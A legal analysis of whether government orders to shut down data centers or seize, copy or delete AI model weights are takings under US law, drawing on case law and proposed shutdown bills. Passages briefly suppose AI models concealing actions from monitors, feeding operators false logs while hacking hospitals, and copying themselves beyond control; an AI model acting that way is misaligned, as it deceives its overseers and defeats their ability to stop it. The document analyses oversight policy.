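# Property, Takings and Due-Process Limits on Compelled Data-Center Shutdown

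## What would a compelled shutdown involve, and whose property would it affect?

A compelled shutdown is a binding government order that makes an owner or operator stop running a facility, a machine or an AI model. Governments have long closed mines, farms, power plants and ordinary businesses for public safety, and the owners have often sued over the cost. Some legislators and researchers now want governments to have the same power over data centers, which house the computers that run AI models, in case a model does serious harm and its developer cannot or will not stop it. No court has ruled on a compelled shutdown of a data center to stop an AI system, so lawyers have to argue by analogy from the older closures. Those analogies fit some kinds of order better than others.

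Most of the powers in question are still proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) counted three serious federal bills or drafts that would let the US government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it passed. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, reserved that power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). California's governor has recommended a similar state power. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI commentary for corporate risk managers, fairly criticizes the lack of detail in both, since neither proposal specifies what evidence would count as an emergency. The closest thing to an actual example is a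 June 2026 export-control directive to the AI developer Anthropic, which Hogg's *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (2026) treated as a new risk for data-center investors.

### The orders a government might give

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of numbers produced by training. Anyone who holds the file can copy it. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto specialised chips and runs them to answer requests, which engineers call inference. Officials can therefore stop a model without closing the building, close the building without touching the file, or take the file and leave everything else running, and each of these actions interferes with different property.

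The mildest order restricts access. The most detailed text on this is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to suspend a single account or pattern of use, end all user access, stop inference and shut the model down. It would also have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider gentler steps, such as slowing the model or disabling one of its capabilities. A developer under an access order loses some sales but keeps its machines, its weights and perhaps most of its customers.

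An order to stop the model goes further, but leaves the chips free for other work. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could give such an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by the model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, concealment of its actions from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

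Either order works only if the developer controls every running copy. When it does not, officials have to turn to the data center. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe a series of escalating responses. The final steps are a shutdown by the data-center operator, a forced disconnection from the internet and a cut in electricity from the grid. They put the power cut last because it is the least precise and most costly step, and they doubt that it would work quickly. On-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events in which they lost their grid connection. The earlier steps can also fail. An operator may refuse or be out of reach, and disconnecting the network requires reaching many private carriers, where one missed path can defeat the effort.

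American officials already use emergency powers over electricity to relieve the grid. An order of October 2026, which Combs (2026) described in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, authorised a power distributor to direct very large customers to switch to their backup supplies if needed. Such an order leaves the computers running, whereas an AI emergency would require shutting them down.

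Officials may also have trouble identifying which data center to close. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutdown as fairly straightforward while a system remains inside data centers, but possibly infeasible once it has spread to personal computers. Officials may therefore close several sites to be sure of closing the right one, at the expense of some owners who had nothing to do with the danger.

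The state might go further than closure and take possession of the property. Officials might seal the server halls and post guards, or remove the machines, perhaps because they do not trust the operator to keep the machines off or because investigators want to examine them. Under closure alone, the owner would still possess its property but be unable to use it.

Orders about the weights are harder to rank. Copying is less drastic than deletion, because the developer keeps its file and can go on using it. But the developer loses sole control over who else holds the file, which may be most of the value for a company that sells access to a secret model. One Senate bill, S. 2938, would require developers to give the Secretary of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. Deletion destroys the asset, and unless a copy survives,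 the developer can recover it only by paying to train the model again. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require a developer under an emergency order to preserve the weights. If officials copy the file and then delete the developer's version, they have in effect seized it.

The scale from mild to severe is only approximate. A month's closure may cost a developer far more money than having a file copied, even though the government acquires the file by copying it and gains only safety from a closure.

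### Who holds what in a data center

A single data center often contains the property of several companies. The landowner may only collect rent. An operator owns or leases the building and its cooling, transformers and generators. Many operators run colocation sites, where tenants rent space and power and install their own computers. A cloud company owns servers and rents out computing time on them. The AI developer owns the model weights and related software, and sometimes the chips. Its customers own none of the equipment, but they have contracts for the service and may have data stored on the machines. Large firms often fill two or three of these roles.

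The same order affects these parties very differently. The table assumes ordinary commercial contracts, but specific terms, especially those on who must keep paying during a government closure, could shift a loss from one party to another.

| Party | What it holds | Effect of a 30-day closure | Effect of seizing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Land and a right to rent | Little, while the tenant pays | None |
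| Data-center operator | Building, cooling and power equipment | Lost fees if tenants may withhold them | Little, unless officials also take control of the premises |
| Cloud company | Servers and chips | Lost rental income while the chips age | Little, unless officials remove the drives |
| AI developer | Weights, software, sometimes chips | Lost sales and delayed training, with rent still to pay | Loss of what may be its main asset |
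| Customers | Service contracts and stored data | Interrupted service | Loss of that model, and possible exposure of data |

The size of a loss is a poor guide to the strength of the legal claim. A hospital that relies on the model might suffer more than the landowner, but the landowner has title to something the order affects, while the hospital has only a contract with another party. Because property guarantees primarily protect property, a party that has lost only business may have no claim against the state and may have to seek compensation from its supplier or insurer.

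Ownership also determines whom officials can usefully order to act. Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity at a colocation site. The adapted model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and feeds the firm false logs. An order to the developer would achieve nothing, because the developer has no operational control over the model. The firm does not know anything is wrong. The colocation operator could cut power to the racks, but it is roughly a landlord that played no part in creating the danger and has other tenants to consider.

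The AI Kill Switch Act would be poorly suited to that case. Its orders go to a "covered entity", which must run the technology or a system that incorporates it, offer it to third parties, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, including its affiliates' earnings. A mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to qualify, and a landlord would not meet the definition either, unless the Secretary used the bill's rulemaking power to widen it.

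### Authority, payment and process

The legal argument rests mainly on two guarantees. The first, in the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, is that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". Courts apply this rule when the government occupies or seizes property and, more sparingly, when a regulation restricts the property's use so severely that the effect is similar. The rule binds the states as well as the federal government.

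The European counterpart is Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights (A1P1), which protects the right of individuals and companies to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. It binds the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union. Its text does not mention compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights often requires it, reasoning that the state must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's.

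People disputing a shutdown tend to conflate three questions: whether the state may order it, whether the state must pay the owner, and what hearing the owner is due.

The authority to compel a shutdown comes from legislation or another recognised legal power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut a runaway system's power both lawfully and fast enough. An owner who thinks officials lack authority will ask a court for an injunction, an order that stops them.

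A government can owe money even for a lawful act. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), explains that the Constitution does not forbid the government to take property without first going through formal proceedings, but it does require just compensation. In eminent domain, the formal route, the government starts the case and in effect admits that it owes something. In inverse condemnation, the owner sues and argues that a taking has already happened. An emergency shutdown would almost certainly lead to an inverse condemnation case, with the government denying that it had taken anything. The government might well win, because it often has no duty to pay when it uses its police power, the general power to regulate for health and safety.

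Due process is about whether the owner gets notice and a fair chance to be heard, either before the shutdown order or soon after it. An owner can have a right to a hearing even if the state owes it no compensation.

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses authority and process, but the bill has no provision for payment. It names the official who may order a shutdown and the incidents that would justify one. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also seek review in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia within 60 days of the order. A developer that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

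That omission would not by itself prevent a claim. Owners who want compensation from the federal government typically sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which, as the Congressional Research Service notes, can award money for a taking but generally cannot grant an injunction. A developer that wanted both to restart its machines and to recover its losses would probably need to sue in two courts, and it could win compensation even if it lost the case over the restart.

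### A hypothetical case

A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. An AI developer leases a 100-megawatt data center from an operator that owns the land and the building. The developer owns the servers, which have five years of useful life left, and serves its customers directly rather than through a cloud company. The developer cannot control one of the models running there. Officials order the whole facility offline for 30 days, then seize that model's weights, leaving the developer without a usable copy.

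The closure also stops the developer's other models at the site, which are harmless. Rent continues to fall due throughout, and nobody has shown that the developer broke any law. For the question of payment, we assume that a statute authorises both the closure and the seizure. Whether a court might halt them is a separate issue. The same events could take place in the United States or in a European state bound by A1P1.

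Thirty days is about 1.6 percent of the servers' remaining life. During that time the site earns no income, and its chips lose value even while idle. The developer can switch the servers back on afterward, but it does not get the weights back.

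## Is an order to switch off a data center a taking under US law?

A 30-day closure order would probably not be a taking. Courts compare the owner's loss with the value of the whole property, and a data center would keep most of its value after a month's closure. An order with no end date could be a taking. If officials took over the building, the government would very likely owe compensation, even if they held it only briefly. The closest precedents concern coal mines, gold mines, lakeside lots, henhouses and failed banks.

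Courts usually ask first whether the government has physically taken the property. If it has, it owes compensation almost automatically. If not, they ask whether its rule has eliminated all of the property's economic value. Most claims fail at both steps, and courts then apply the Penn Central balancing test, under which owners usually lose.

### Have officials taken possession?

The Supreme Court treats any permanent physical occupation of property as a taking, however small. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), New York law required landlords to let a cable company put its equipment on their buildings. The Court found a taking even though the equipment took up about one and a half cubic feet and had almost no economic effect, as the Congressional Research Service notes. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court extended this rule to visits, finding a taking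 where California had required farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year.

*Loretto* and *Cedar Point* help an owner only if someone enters the property or something is left on it. A shutdown law could involve both. If officials permanently attached a government-owned cutoff switch to the server racks, the data-center operator could rely on *Loretto*. The operator would have a weaker case if the law made it buy and install its own switch, since the *Loretto* majority distinguished rules that require landlords to supply their own smoke detectors and fire extinguishers. It would also be hard to show that an inspection is a taking, because the *Cedar Point* majority accepted that a government may require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit, and it treated an isolated trespass as an ordinary civil wrong rather than a taking.

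Two wartime mining cases resemble a data-center shutdown order more closely. In 1943 the federal government took possession of the Pewee Coal Company's mine, along with many others, to avert a national strike. The company's managers kept producing coal as agents of the government. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the company's property and upheld an award of $2,241.26, the cost of a wage increase during the government's control.

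In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The order stayed in force until mid-1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the order was not a taking, because the government had not occupied the mines, used them or taken possession of their equipment.

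The Court asked whether the government had taken control of the property or had only told the owner to stop using it, not how much the owner had lost. Pewee Coal, which kept producing, therefore won a small award, while the gold-mine owners, who lost more than two years of production, got nothing.

Central Eureka is therefore the government's best precedent for a closure. In our hypothetical, the developer switches off its servers because officials order it to, and it keeps the keys, the lease and the machines throughout. If officials instead changed the locks and posted guards for the same 30 days, the developer would cite Pewee Coal. The government would answer that it had wanted Pewee's coal, whereas it has no use for an idle data center. That difference is real but probably not enough to excuse the government from paying. Justice Stevens (2002), in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council,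 Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, cited Pewee Coal for a "categorical duty" to pay when the government takes possession for a public purpose, and safety is a public purpose too. So even if two closures cost the developer the same amount, the government could owe compensation only for the one in which it took possession.

Owners have two good replies to Central Eureka. First, the Court was judging a wartime order, made when the government controlled nearly every resource in the economy, and courts may not defer as much to the government over a dangerous AI model in peacetime. Second, Justice Harlan argued in dissent that a gold mine can only be used to mine gold, so an order to stop mining had much the same effect as a seizure. A hall of specialised AI chips has more possible uses than a gold mine, but only slightly more if the order forbids the owner to run anything on the chips.

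The next section covers the seizure of the weights, which follows the closure in our hypothetical case and raises the possession question much more clearly.

### Has the order destroyed all of the property's value?

An owner who keeps possession can still win automatically by showing a total loss. The rule comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later the state barred him from building houses on them. The Supreme Court held that a regulation which removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, whatever its purpose, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. (That exception may matter a great deal for a dangerous AI system, and a later section deals with it.)

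The total-loss rule is hard to satisfy. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), an owner who could not fill his wetlands said he had lost more than $3 million, but his land was still worth $200,000 because he could build a house on it. The Court held that this was not a total loss. In our hypothetical case, the operator's land and building would retain far more value than that, even under a long closure. The tenant would keep paying rent, and if it eventually left, the building's cooling equipment and 100-megawatt grid connection would attract other tenants.

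The servers lose value faster, but the total-loss rule may not cover them because they are personal property, meaning movable things rather than land. The Supreme Court has never applied the rule to personal property. The *Lucas* majority remarked that an owner of personal property ought to know that new regulation might make it worthless, because states have traditionally exercised close control over commerce. The Court repeated the point in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), while holding that the government must pay when it physically takes movable goods.

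Server owners could argue that the remark in *Lucas* does not cover their servers, because the Court said it applied "at least" to goods whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. A developer runs its servers for years as part of a fixed plant, much as a factory owner runs its machines, and does not hold them for sale. This seems a fair reading of the passage, but the developer would be asking a court to make new law.

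Even if the rule covered servers, *Tahoe-Sierra* would make it hard to apply to a temporary closure. The regional planning agency for Lake Tahoe had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake's water. Landowners argued that they had lost all use of their property for that period and that the agency owed them compensation. The federal trial judge found that the ban was a total taking while it lasted, but the appeals court said the owners had lost only a "temporal slice" of their ownership.

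The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court, six to three. The majority reasoned that a temporary ban does not make land worthless, because the value returns when the ban ends. It added that if every temporary loss of use were a taking, officials would owe money for normal delays in issuing building permits. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that a moratorium can be a taking but is not always one, and that a ban lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

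The landowners also made their case harder by challenging the ban on its face, arguing that merely enacting it was a taking. They also did not appeal the trial judge's finding that they would lose under the Penn Central test. An AI developer that brought evidence of its actual losses would not be bound by those choices.

The developer has a better argument, based on how quickly its servers become outdated. Owners around Lake Tahoe typically held a lot for 25 years before building on it, and the 32-month moratorium was about a tenth of that time. The same 32 months would be more than half of the five years left in our developer's servers. A moratorium does little harm to land, but chips become outdated even while switched off, so the Court's assumption that value will return when the ban ends is only partly true of a data center. This argument is much stronger against a two-year closure than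 against a 30-day one.

The most prominent recent total-loss claim by a technology company failed because the owner could sell. A 2024 federal statute gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, 270 days to sell the app or lose access to the American market. TikTok argued, among other things, that the law was an automatic taking. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia rejected that claim in December 2024 because ByteDance might sell the whole business or its American part, and so had not lost everything. TikTok objected that China would block a sale, and the court replied that the obstacle would then be China rather than the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge in January 2025 but did not address the takings question.

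A developer facing an emergency closure would not get nine months to look for a buyer. But it could still sell its servers while they were off, or move them to another site if the order covered only the building. A court that followed the TikTok reasoning would count either option as remaining value. An order that barred the developer from both running any model anywhere and selling its chips would come much closer to a total loss.

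### How large a loss, measured against what?

That leaves the Penn Central test, named after a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal. New York had designated the station a landmark and refused to let its owner build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court found no taking after looking at the economic impact on the owner, its investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. The Court also considered the property as a whole, so the owner could not argue that the airspace above the station was separate property that the city had taken completely.

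Developers can also use Penn Central to support their side. The Court stressed that the railroad could go on using the station exactly as it had for 65 years. A shutdown order interrupts an existing use, which is a more serious interference than forbidding a new tower.

A takings claim over a short closure is weakest on economic impact. A 30-day closure costs the developer about 1.6 percent of what its servers could earn in their remaining five years, if they earn the same amount every month. That assumption favors the government, because AI chips earn most when they are new. If earnings fell by 30 percent a year, a closure at the start of the five years would cost about 3.5 percent of the five-year total. The table extends both calculations but leaves out the rent that the developer still has to pay and any customers who never come back.

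| Length of closure | Share of lifetime earnings lost, if earnings are steady | Share lost, if earnings fall 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 6 months | 10% | 20% |
| 1 year | 20% | 36% |
| 32 months | 53% | 74% |

No set percentage loss makes a regulation a taking, but owners have lost cases over much larger losses than those in the top row. In a 1993 pension case, the Supreme Court cited with approval two old zoning decisions in which owners had lost roughly 75 percent and more than 90 percent of their property's value and recovered nothing. *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011) is a closer comparison on duration. Congress had kept the owner of a subsidised apartment building in a low-rent program for about five years longer than the owner had expected. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in takings suits against the federal government, measured the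 lost income against the value of the whole property rather than against those five years alone. The loss came to 18 percent, and the court found no taking.

The owner's lawyers would prefer to measure the loss by the change in profit instead. Suppose the site takes in $10 million a month and costs $9 million to run, of which $7 million is rent, debt and other spending that continues when the servers are off. A month's closure turns a $1 million profit into a $7 million loss, a fall of 800 percent. That figure is accurate, but it shows very little about how much of the property's value has been lost.

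This is essentially what happened in the egg case, probably the best single guide to how a data-center claim would fare. In 1990 the US Department of Agriculture traced salmonella outbreaks to three Indiana farms owned by Rose Acre Farms, a family company with millions of hens. The department had issued emergency rules without first inviting public comment. They barred the company from selling eggs from infected flocks across state lines as table eggs, so it had to send them for pasteurization, for use in products such as cake mixes. One or more of the farms remained under restriction for 25 months. Nationally, the rules covered 38 flocks and diverted more than 1.3 billion eggs between 1990 and 1994.

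Rose Acre sued in 1992 and won twice at trial. The first judgment awarded it about $6.2 million for eggs and hens. After an appeal sent the case back, the trial judge found that the restrictions had cut the company's profit by 219 percent, meaning that it lost more than it would otherwise have earned. He awarded about $5.4 million, or $8.7 million with interest, fees and expenses. The Federal Circuit reversed that award in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (Chief Judge Michel, 2009), leaving the company with nothing for its eggs after more than 16 years of litigation. The court did not consider the economic impact severe, and it thought the character of the government's action strongly favored the government.

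Bill Wade, an economist who writes about takings, criticized the decision in *Of shoes and ships, eggs and farms*. He complained that nobody involved, including the judges, had worked out whether the property at stake was the eggs or the farms that produced them, or whether to measure the harm by revenue, profit or the fall in value. He has a point, and the same confusion could easily arise with a data center. The relevant property could be the servers, the lease, the site as a going concern or the developer's whole business. The more the court counts as the property, the smaller the loss appears. But a 30-day closure looks small on nearly every measure based on value, so owners would need a court to measure the loss by monthly profit, which the Federal Circuit declined to do for Rose Acre.

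A short closure can also become a long one, as happened with some of Rose Acre's henhouses. To have the restrictions lifted, the company generally had to remove the hens, clean and disinfect the house, and pass an inspection. According to the trial judge, some houses stood empty for long periods while the company waited for inspectors, who then only looked around with flashlights. An AI developer might find it harder to get an order lifted, because there is no agreed test for showing that a model has become safe. If officials kept renewing a 30-day order for lack of such a test, a court ought to count the total length of the closure.

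### What could the owner reasonably have expected?

The expectations factor protects people who relied on the law at the time they invested. Our developer bought its servers when running AI models was lawful and no statute let officials close a data center over a model's behavior, so it has a reasonable initial argument. The government would reply that a company working with a technology widely regarded as dangerous should have expected controls, and would cite the banking cases.

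Regulators have long had the power to close failing banks, and the owners sometimes sue. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992), the owner of a savings institution argued that federal officials had physically occupied its premises, which should have triggered the strict rule from *Loretto*. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument because the owner had chosen to enter a business in which regulators could take control if an institution got into trouble, so it had never had the right to keep them out. The court rejected a claim by the holding company of a New York bank in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994) for much the same reason.

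*Branch v. United States* (1995) went further and is more troubling for data-center owners. When a large New England bank failed, regulators charged its losses to a sister bank in Maine under a federal law that made affiliated banks liable for one another's losses. The Maine bank could not pay, so regulators closed it too, and the Federal Circuit found no taking. A cloud company or colocation operator would be in a similar position if officials shut it down because of someone else's model.

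The analogy to banks is limited, however. A bank cannot open without a charter, and it gets federal deposit insurance in return for submitting to supervision. The government's power to seize banks was also law long before most of their shareholders invested. An AI developer has needed no comparable license and received no comparable guarantee, so at present the bank cases seem to weaken the developer's expectations only slightly.

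If Congress passed one of the shutdown bills now before it, a developer that bought chips after the law came into force would know that officials could switch them off, and that knowledge would weaken its takings claim. The change would come quickly, because a company that replaces its hardware every five years would soon own almost nothing bought under the old law. Landowners would keep their older expectations for much longer. But in *Palazzolo* the Supreme Court refused to let a state defeat every claim simply because the owner had acquired the property after the restriction, so buying with notice would not automatically end a developer's case.

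### Who should bear the cost of stopping the danger?

The character factor is the vaguest part of the Penn Central test, but in a shutdown case it would often be the most important. Courts view a measure more favorably when it prevents harm from the owner's own property than when it makes a few owners pay for something the public wants. For this reason, the Federal Circuit weighed the factor strongly against Rose Acre, whose farms investigators had linked to outbreaks of disease. A developer whose model is breaking into hospital computer systems would be in no better position. If the danger is grave enough, the government may be able to avoid the Penn Central test altogether by invoking the separate doctrines of nuisance and public necessity.

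The argument is much weaker for property that poses no danger, such as the developer's other models in our hypothetical case. Owners of such property would cite *Yancey v. United States* (1990), in which the Federal Circuit held that the government had to pay after a federal quarantine affected a farm's healthy breeding turkeys. The trial judge in Rose Acre's case relied on *Yancey*, but the appeals court said the comparison was not enough without a proper analysis of the economic impact. *Yancey* shows that a real threat to public health does not defeat every claim, though it does not guarantee payment to every innocent owner.

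If officials closed several data centers to stop one model, an owner with no connection to that model would have the strongest claim, because it would have lost income purely for the public's benefit. The Supreme Court has long said that the Takings Clause is meant to stop the government from making some people alone carry burdens that the whole public should fairly share. The owner would still have to show a serious loss, and a closure of a few days would hardly qualify.

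For the 30-day closure, economic impact strongly favors the government, and expectations somewhat favor the developer. The character of the government's action depends on whose property was dangerous. A court weighing all three factors would most likely find that the closure was not a taking, though the colocation operator or an unconnected neighbor would have a better case on character than the developer.

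### What changes if the order has no end date?

If an order is indefinite, the government can't make its easiest argument, that the owner need only wait. After a year of closure, the servers have lost between a fifth and roughly a third of their lifetime earnings on the assumptions in the table, and the Supreme Court's remark about special skepticism starts to apply. After 32 months the loss is well over half. Losses of that size give the owner a serious claim under the Penn Central test, though they do not guarantee payment.

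A court would also look closely at what the order forbids. If officials permanently ban one model but let the developer run others on the same chips, the hardware keeps most of its value. If they close one building for good but let the developer move its servers, the developer loses roughly the cost of moving plus the income it misses in the meantime, and the operator bears the main loss. A permanent order to stop all computing at the site, with no sale or removal of the equipment, would most resemble the law in *Lucas*. Even then, the landowner might fail to show a total loss, because it could use the site for something else, and the server owner would have to persuade a court that the total-loss rule covers personal property.

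Lifting the order would limit the compensation the government owes but would not necessarily eliminate it. The Supreme Court held in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) that once a regulation has become a taking, the government must pay for the period it was in force, even if it later repeals the regulation. The owner must still prove that the closure was a taking, which *Tahoe-Sierra* makes difficult if the closure was short.

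### The Hill County lawsuit

A developer has raised some of these arguments in a lawsuit over data centers, though the case did not concern a dangerous AI system. On May 12, 2026, commissioners in rural Hill County, Texas, voted three to two to stop new data-center construction outside the county's towns for up to a year. RCM Hill, which was planning a 1,235-megawatt data center there, sued two weeks later. Goldenstein (2026) reported that the ban appeared to be the first of its kind in Texas and that the company wanted $100 million in damages.

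The filing, RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), is a useful list of arguments owners can make. The company had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million on the project. It had contracts to buy more than 800 acres at about $100,000 an acre, while most of the land was appraised at $7,100 an acre for other uses. The county had also confirmed in a letter that it had no zoning plan and required no building permit, which is about the strongest evidence of investment-backed expectations an owner could have. The company also argued that the county had singled out data centers to bear the whole burden of a study of all industrial development.

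Its most interesting argument was about timing. To keep its place in a state-wide process for connecting large users to the grid, the company had to certify by July 2026 that it had all required local approvals. It said that the ban made this impossible and threatened to delay its electricity supply by about two years. A ban of one year, or even a few months, could therefore do damage that lasted much longer than the ban itself. An AI developer might make a similar argument if a 30-day closure caused it to miss a customer's contract deadline, although a court might treat that as an indirect loss that requires no compensation.

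The claim that the ban was automatically a taking looks weak. At $7,100 an acre, the land is still worth about 7 percent of the contract price. The owner in *Palazzolo* kept a slightly smaller share of the value he claimed, and he lost his argument that the loss was total. RCM Hill tried to avoid this by basing its claim on its contracts instead of the land, arguing that a right to pay $100,000 an acre for land worth $7,100 has a value below zero. This ingenious argument depends on treating the ban as permanent, but the buyers of data-center sites would presumably have come back if the ban had ended on schedule.

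The company's Penn Central claim was stronger, mainly because of the county's letter and the size of the threatened loss. But much of its case rested on the argument that the county had no legal power to impose the ban. The county attorney had told the commissioners the same thing before they voted. *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, also treated the limits on Texas counties' power as a central question in the suit. That argument would not help our hypothetical developer, because a statute authorizes the closure.

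The county repealed the ban on June 4 and replaced it with a checklist of information that developers must supply. County leaders said they wanted to protect taxpayers from liability, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). They also hoped the repeal would end the suit quickly, but the company continued it, according to Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). The company had already argued in its complaint, in line with *First English*, that repeal could not undo a taking.

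RCM Hill has since withdrawn the suit. KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County* reports that, under a settlement, the county will pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees, a thousandth of the sum the company had demanded. The case ended without a ruling on whether the ban was a taking, and the small payment is poor evidence either way because the company had already got the ban lifted.

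## Is seizing, copying or deleting model weights a taking?

Seizing the weights is much more likely to be a taking than closing the building for 30 days. After a seizure, officials hold something valuable that the developer no longer has, and the government normally has to pay for property it acquires that way. The answer is less clear if officials only copy or delete the weights, and courts have decided only a few cases about takings of information.

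### Are weights property at all?

The Takings Clause protects only private property, which the Constitution does not define. Courts look to other law, usually state law, to find out what a person owns. Copyright, patent or trade-secret law might protect model weights, but the first two fit them badly.

Musser explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical training process produces model weights. A patent requires an invention specific enough to describe in an application, but most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how. Even a patent would be a weak basis for a takings claim. The Federal Circuit held in 2006 that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents, and the Supreme Court in 2018 called patents "public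 franchises", which the executive branch can sometimes cancel.

That leaves trade-secret law, which protects information that gives a business an advantage because its competitors don't have it. Weights fit that description well if the developer keeps them secret. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property protected by the Takings Clause.

Monsanto had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its pesticides. The data had cost the company more than $23.6 million. A 1978 law let the agency use one company's data to judge a rival's application and disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property.

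The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not mention disclosure of such data, so the company had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. From then until September 1978, the law expressly guaranteed that the agency would not disclose trade secrets or use them for a rival's benefit without consent. Breaking that guarantee would be a taking unless the company received adequate compensation through the law's arbitration process. After September 1978, Monsanto knew the new rules when it submitted data in exchange for permission to sell its products, so it could not object when the agency followed them.

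A trade secret lasts only as long as it stays secret. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download has no trade secret left for officials to take, although it still owns its drives. If a runaway model had copied itself onto other people's machines, the government could argue that the developer's secret was also gone before officials arrived. That argument would probably fail if only a few outsiders had the file and none of them knew what it was, but it would get stronger as copies spread.

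### Carrying off the drives

When officials remove the only drives that hold the weights, the owner's best precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. Federal rules meant to keep prices up required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, which the government then sold or gave away. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the raisins, plus a penalty of more than $200,000. The appeals court ruled for the government, partly because it thought movable goods deserved less protection than land and partly because growers kept a right to any profits left over from the sales, but the Supreme Court rejected both reasons.

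Drives are movable property too, so under *Horne* the government would have to pay something for them. It is less clear whether it would also have to pay for the model weights stored on them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive that costs a few hundred dollars. The government might offer to pay only for the hardware.

If the developer has no other copy of the weights, a court should reject an offer to pay only for the drives. In *Monsanto* the justices described property as a group of rights "to possess, use and dispose of" a thing, and the developer has lost all three in both the weights and the drives. But *Monsanto* concerned disclosure and use, and *Horne* concerned raisins, so the developer would be combining two precedents, neither of which quite covers its case.

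### Taking a copy

If the developer keeps its file and goes on using it, its claim is much weaker. The nearest recent case is the D.C. Circuit's *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick B. Garland* (2023). Valancourt is a small press that reprints rare fiction. In 2018 the Copyright Office demanded a free copy of each of 341 of its books for the Library of Congress and threatened fines if it refused. The office later reduced the number to 240. The appeals court held that the demand was a taking because Valancourt would have lost the physical books and received nothing in return. As in *Horne*, the option of paying a fine instead did not change that result.

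During the lawsuit, the government offered to accept electronic copies. The judges expressly declined to decide whether demanding them would also be a taking. The trial judge had thought it "not at all clear" how rules developed for land would apply to sending a digital file. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the case, according to a letter to Congress from the Department of Justice (2024), so the question remains open.

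Whether copying an AI developer's weights counts as a taking could therefore depend on how officials obtain the copy, even though the economic loss is nearly identical. If officials make the developer hand over a drive, it can cite *Valancourt*, at least for the drive. If they make it upload the file, no physical object changes hands and the developer has to rely on *Monsanto*.

*Monsanto* partly supports the developer's claim. The Court called the right to exclude others central to the definition of a trade secret, and it did not matter that the company could still use its data after disclosure. But in the Court's account, disclosure to others or use by them destroyed the property right. The EPA had held the company's data for years, and the Court did not treat possession alone as a taking. If officials kept a copy of the weights sealed while they investigated an incident, a court would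 probably find no taking, because competitors would learn nothing from it.

If an agency ran the copy for its own work, rather than just keeping it, it would get for free what other customers pay for. That looks much more like the government's appropriation of raisins. A developer with large government contracts could show a real loss even if no competitor saw the file.

The government could also try to require a copy of the weights as a condition of a license to run powerful models. *Monsanto* supports this, since the company had accepted the 1978 rules in order to sell pesticides. In *Horne*, the government made the same argument about raisins and lost. The majority saw a license to sell dangerous chemicals as a special government benefit, but selling raisins as an ordinary use of one's own property.

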